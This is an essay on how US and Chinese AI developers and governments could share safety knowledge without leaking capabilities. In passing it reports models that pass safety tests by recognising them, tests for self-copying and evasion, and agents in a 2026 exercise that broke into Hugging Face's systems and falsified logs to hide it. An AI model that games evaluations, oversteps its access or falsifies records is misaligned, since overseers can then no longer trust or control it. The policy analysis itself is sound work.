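| The speaker does not recognise it as sensitive | 5 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The speaker knows that it is secret | 5 | 24 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 20 | | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Restraint has no effect on 15 of the 20 insights, but it nearly halves the head start because the five it protects would otherwise have stayed secret for two years. It would achieve less if those five reached the rival faster by other routes. For example, if an engineer who knows all five took a job with the rival six months after the meeting, restraint would reduce the total head start only from 2.75 months to 2.15.

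## What silence costs in safety knowledge, and how meetings try to share it

A participant who answers every technical question with "I can't talk about that" protects her company's training methods, but she also withholds information about safety tests that proved misleading, unannounced accidents and safeguards that users got around.

Suppose an American company discovers that its model passes a common safety test only because it recognises the test. A Chinese company that relies on the same test may release a dangerous model in good faith, and the damage might spread beyond China. Nobody there would know to ask about the flaw, so someone who knows about it has to volunteer the warning.

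The steelmakers in von Hippel's study guarded some know-how because it was worth more while competitors lacked it. Safety lessons often work the other way, because a company can lose money when a competitor doesn't know them. In an invented example, a warning from an American company lowers the chance of a serious accident at a Chinese company from 3% to 2%, and such an accident would cost the American company $500 million. Giving the warning is then worth $5 million on average to the American company, even with nothing in return. The company therefore does better by giving the warning if the explanation also reveals a training trick worth $2 million, but not if the trick is worth $8 million. Meeting organisers therefore need to find safety lessons that people can explain without giving away much else.

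University researchers already share a good deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American safety research has no foreign co-authors. But many unpublished failures happened inside companies. Guest and Williams expect a discussion of newly published research to leak very little. They also think it would be more productive if participants could describe problems they had seen in unreleased systems, though that would raise the risk of a leak.

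### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall is one of 22 co-authors from universities and research institutes, who set out to compare areas of safety research by how risky it is for rivals to work on them together. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

1. The research could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
2. It could help the rival in particular, and so narrow the leader's advantage.
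3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Estimating how much damage an AI-run cyber attack could do to a country's networks, for example, may require detailed knowledge of those networks.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then rate four areas in which rivals have begun to cooperate, or in which prominent voices have called for it:

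| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

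Verification mechanisms let one party check another's claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Confirming the claim doesn't improve the model, and the parties can limit the checks to facts they all already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so the host knows what the visitors can see.

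Verification still carries some risk. Partners who build a check into a chip may need to know a lot about the chip, and an inspector counting processors in a data centre will also see how the building is guarded. A partner might also plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

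Protocols are written procedures, such as those for assessing a model before release or deciding what counts as an AI incident. They get the lowest rating on all four risks because they mostly put shared knowledge into an agreed form, and writing them doesn't require access to a partner's models. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own products. Chinese companies have pushed telecommunications standards that suit them, though Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

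If a topic is safe to discuss because everyone already knows the material, nobody learns much from discussing it. Companies can't learn from a protocol about a failure that only a competitor has seen, but they can use one to agree in advance how the competitor should pass on the warning. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks and left the benefits to later work. Their ratings are also judgements, since nobody has measured how much information leaks from each kind of project.

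Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, scores worse because people can use it for almost anything. A partner could train a harmful system on it or tamper with it, though the others would be more likely to notice than if the partner worked on its own machines.

### Why joint testing is sensitive

Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, are riskier to share than protocols because the techniques that bring out a dangerous ability can also make a model better at ordinary work. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers use this instruction, and some developers have since built it into their products.

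A test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous ability a score to aim for. The questions and marking scheme for a test on biological weapons or cyber attacks may contain specialist knowledge that a government would not want to hand over. Partners in a joint test may even need access to each other's models.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still cooperate in parts of this area. Two countries could work together on testing whether models give false or biased answers, or how well they perform in different languages. They could also study whether a model did well only because its training data contained the test questions. Such research would help a company avoid false confidence in its results without teaching it how to build anything.

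### A second list of safer topics

Guest and Williams had drawn up a list of topics for unofficial dialogues a year earlier. They expected these to carry little risk as long as participants kept to public information about their systems:

- what developers have learned about practices such as outside audits
- national regulation, including whether one regulator works better than several
- international institutions, and "red lines" that no developer should cross
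- ways of keeping dangerous AI from spreading to other countries
- how an accident or misuse could lead to a catastrophe
- technical safety methods that do little to make a model more useful
- the organisation of model evaluations, and the technical details of some of them

Among technical methods, they favour those that restrain or monitor a system. Anomaly detection, for example, flags unusual behaviour that may signal a new danger, and power aversion discourages a system from acquiring money or influence it doesn't need. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. It is particularly suitable for cooperation because the systems may belong to different companies, none of which can solve the problem alone.

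The two lists overlap on much of this but differ on which technical details about evaluations are safe to share. Guest and Williams separate offensive abilities, such as helping to build a bioweapon, from evasive ones, such as copying itself to a server outside the developer's control. They would share technical details about testing only for evasive abilities, because a rival could hardly use those abilities as a weapon against the other country. Bucknall and colleagues worry about techniques that draw out strong performance on any dangerous or dual-use task. A test of whether a model can copy itself is therefore lower-risk on Guest and Williams's list but may be sensitive on Bucknall and colleagues' list. Guest and Williams partly concede this, accepting that such a test might help people build better AI agents.

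The lists conflict less than they seem to over protecting model weights. Guest and Williams give detailed information about weight security as an example of what not to share. Bucknall and colleagues include security standards for weights under protocols, their safest area, but they would share only high-level standards and keep each developer's own defences confidential.

A more serious difference is that Guest and Williams treat unintended capabilities disclosure as a separate danger, while none of the four risks in the later framework quite covers it. An engineer who helps draft a protocol on testing for self-copying might reveal no method and no secret about national infrastructure, but the other side could still learn something from her sudden interest in the subject.

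### Locks for a rival's bombs

Rivals have shared a safety device before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans gained from this even if they got nothing in return, because a Soviet officer acting on his own could have started a war.

Bucknall and colleagues take the example from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who published a study of such transfers in 2024. This transfer was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons.

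According to Ding, more complex devices are harder to share because designers have to pass on tacit knowledge as well as a basic idea, which requires closer contact and more trust. Later locks were also built deep into the warhead, so fully explaining one would have meant describing part of the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan suspected that locks from the United States might contain a hidden switch for disabling its warheads, like the backdoors that worry Bucknall and colleagues.

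Some AI safety knowledge resembles the early locks. "Check whether your model can tell that it is being tested" is a useful warning that reveals almost nothing about how to train a model. A filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons is more like the later locks. It relies on a list of questions and answers that someone has judged dangerous, and explaining the filter fully would mean handing over that list.

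The comparison is imperfect because many AI safety methods also make a model more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the explosion bigger. Still, the locks had some military value, since a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely without losing control of them. The Americans evidently thought the locks were worth sharing anyway.

### Trust and suspicion at Pugwash

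If complex safety knowledge passes only between people who trust each other, organisers have to create that trust among rivals. The scientists who founded the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear arms believed that scientists could temporarily set aside their national loyalties. Guest and colleagues cite the historians Kraft and Sachse, who found that this was largely a myth, but that believing it helped preserve some goodwill when relations between the participants' countries were at their worst. Limited trust was apparently enough to keep the participants talking.

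Suspicion of Pugwash came mostly from outside the group. In the United States, it lost credibility because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman many Americans considered too sympathetic to communism. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American ones did, and some scientists missed meetings because they couldn't get visas. Chinese scientists played only a small part, so Pugwash is better evidence about rivalry in general than about China.

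The organisers considered confidentiality essential to frank discussion. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists met to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, instead invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this had kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's recommendations. But Asilomar was an easier case, because only five of its 139 participants came from the Soviet Union, by Guest and colleagues' count, and most of the others worked in the United States or allied countries.

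AI dialogues have usually followed Pugwash's example and published only a joint statement. Because a participant's employer then can't check what she said, it may well restrict her in advance.

### What each rule gives up

Organisers and employers have several ways to keep capability knowledge out of a dialogue. All of them also keep out some safety knowledge.

The simplest safeguard for these meetings is a rule against sharing technical specifics. Under it, a tester can say that her company's tests underestimated a model, but perhaps not that this happened because the model had too few attempts at each task. That explanation is much more useful to other testers, but also to anyone who wants to get better performance from a model.

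Guest and colleagues also suggest an agenda of conceptual questions, such as how an AI system might come to pursue goals that its developers never intended. Discussing these reveals little about any company's methods. But the same report also recommends technical sessions, because technical problems more often have a right answer that people can work towards together. Berg thought that the scientists at Asilomar found the technical discussions especially interesting, including one about creating organisms that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. A purely conceptual meeting may be safe but rather dull for the people whose help the organisers need most.

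Vetting can keep out people who are likely to break the rules, but it also tends to favour people the organisers already know and to exclude blunt people who might be the first to admit that a safeguard doesn't work. Guest and colleagues want participants with a range of views about the other country, including hawkish ones, so that outsiders don't dismiss the meeting as a gathering of friends. More cautious vetting makes that range harder to achieve.

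Researchers who work at the frontier know the most valuable secrets, and they are also the first to see how the newest models fail. If a meeting leaves them out, the remaining participants can discuss problems in public models, which may be a generation behind, or problems that a company has already chosen to announce.

An employer can also require its staff to clear their remarks beforehand. Someone who knows the company's secrets can spot a sensitive detail that the speaker would miss, but nobody can clear the answer to an unexpected question. Unofficial diplomacy works best when people analyse a problem together instead of repeating positions, and reading a prepared statement is close to repeating a position. The reviewer also has more reason to block a remark than to approve it, because his company will blame him for a leak but is unlikely to thank him for a lesson that prevented an accident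 in Shanghai.

An employer could lessen this problem by clearing topics and facts instead of exact wording. For example, it might allow an engineer to describe three known failures in her own words, as long as she says nothing about the training data. She could then answer follow-up questions without checking with her employer. The employer would have to set these limits before every meeting and trust her to stay within them.

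Compiling a shared glossary carries less risk than any of these discussions. Some AI safety terms differ slightly in meaning between English and Chinese, and experts can clear up the resulting misunderstandings without discussing anyone's models. Guest and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a joint glossary helped the United States and China cooperate on nuclear security.

### Exchanging test methods in 2026

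The official dialogue of 2026 raises the same problems, because the two governments plan to compare ways of testing models and to warn each other of serious incidents.

Before the May summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Bucknall's co-authors, proposed limits for such an exchange. In Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, he suggests that the two sides discuss how best to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He says they should not explain the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Within these limits, officials could presumably compare how long a red team works, how independent it is and who can delay a release.

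Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) draw the boundaries differently in a piece for Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They would keep three subjects out of the talks: American export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to American models. They want each side to feel free to share its approaches and tools for a short list of risks, including cyber attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Guest and Williams thought a country would be most reluctant to share its tests in these areas. Officials preparing the exchange will need both MacCarthy and Schonander's limits, which mostly keep political disputes out of the talks, and Singer's, which protect particular pieces of knowledge.

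Proposals for these meetings also differ somewhat on who should attend. Singer wants the American government to work closely with the leading developers, because they can recognise when a remark would give away intellectual property. He acknowledges that companies have interests of their own, and a company might call something secret just because it is embarrassing. MacCarthy and Schonander emphasise technical experts from government agencies, who probably know fewer commercial secrets but may find it harder to notice when one is being revealed.

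Safety and competition quickly become hard to separate when companies decide who can use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and it let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their defences. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Caution is reasonable because a tool that finds flaws can also help attackers. But Chinese hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they may remain exposed until someone publishes a fix.

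It is unclear how much the two sides would learn from comparing tests. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. If each side can already find the same dangers, an exchange would reveal fewer secrets than people fear, though both sides would also learn less than people hope. Comparing tests would be most useful where the results differ, because one of the tests may be missing something.

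### What an incident report must contain

Reporting incidents is a different task from comparing tests, because the receiver may need the information within hours. One incident of 2026 gives an idea of what the channel might have to handle. VOA describes how nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models got into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Suppose that agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital's network. A useful report to Beijing would need to cover at least the following:

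| What the report contains | Why the other side needs it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| When it began, which systems the agents reached and whether they are still active | To limit the damage | How well the developer can track its own agents |
| Whether anyone ordered the intrusion, and the evidence | To decide whether it is an attack | That an unreleased model or secret test exists |
| How the agents got in | To close the gap | A method that others could copy |
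| What task the agents had been given | To predict what they might do next | How the company trains or tests its models |
| What stopped them | To stop similar agents | The safeguards, and where they are weak |

The United States could send all this in stages. A first message could give the time, the affected systems, a statement that the company has shut the agents down, and someone to call. The hospital's technicians could discover much of that anyway, so the message would save them time while revealing little. The causes could follow weeks later, after the developer has fixed the weakness and decided how much to explain.

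Intent is harder to prove. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had ordered an attack would also claim that it was an accident. Detailed logs would be more convincing than a promise, but they would reveal more about the company's systems, and they are less reliable if agents can falsify them. Verification research could help, for example by developing records that an agent can't alter and that a rival can check without seeing everything else.

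The two governments also need to decide which incidents to report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. A threshold based on harm would be easy to defend but would leave out near misses that other developers could learn from. But if companies had to report every near miss, a rival could estimate how many agents they were testing.

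Developers have to tell their own governments what went wrong before any of this can work, and they have reasons not to. The export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed a report by outside researchers who had bypassed a safeguard. Another company might conclude that admitting a failure could take its product off the market. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident and on who should receive which details. Protecting companies that report honestly would probably matter just as much.

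### The case against talking

Sceptics of these talks have several objections. One, which Guest and Williams report from American policymakers, is that the United States has to make concessions to China just to have a dialogue. The 2024 talks in Geneva gave this complaint some support. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Singer would reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

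Another objection is that China may not keep its word. The United States and China both belong to the group that agreed the rules on nuclear exports, yet the United States has accused China of breaking its commitments by supplying Pakistan. A promise about AI would be harder to check than one about reactor parts, and a company that believed it might relax its own precautions.

A third worry comes from people who take AI risks seriously. To persuade someone that AI could cause a catastrophe, a speaker usually has to argue that it will be very powerful, and the listener may then want to build it first. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people react this way, at least for a time, though they offer this only as anecdote. They advise facilitators to spend little time on military uses, which are especially likely to make people think about winning.

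MacCarthy and Schonander's main answer is that each side should use the talks to describe what it does about a risk, rather than to negotiate, and then act for its own reasons whether or not the other does the same. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, because neither leader made human control of his own weapons depend on the other's agreement. Chris McGuire, who supports tighter export controls, also sees room for cooperation on safety, but he wants the talks to lead to agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

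An exchange without commitments deals well with the objection about broken promises, since neither side has to rely on one. It does less about the concessions needed to bring China into talks, and it doesn't stop an official who hears about a dangerous capability from deciding that his country needs it too. It also gives neither government a way to make the other disclose a failure. If an American official describes a failure and hears only published guidelines in return, she will have good reason to share less at the next meeting.
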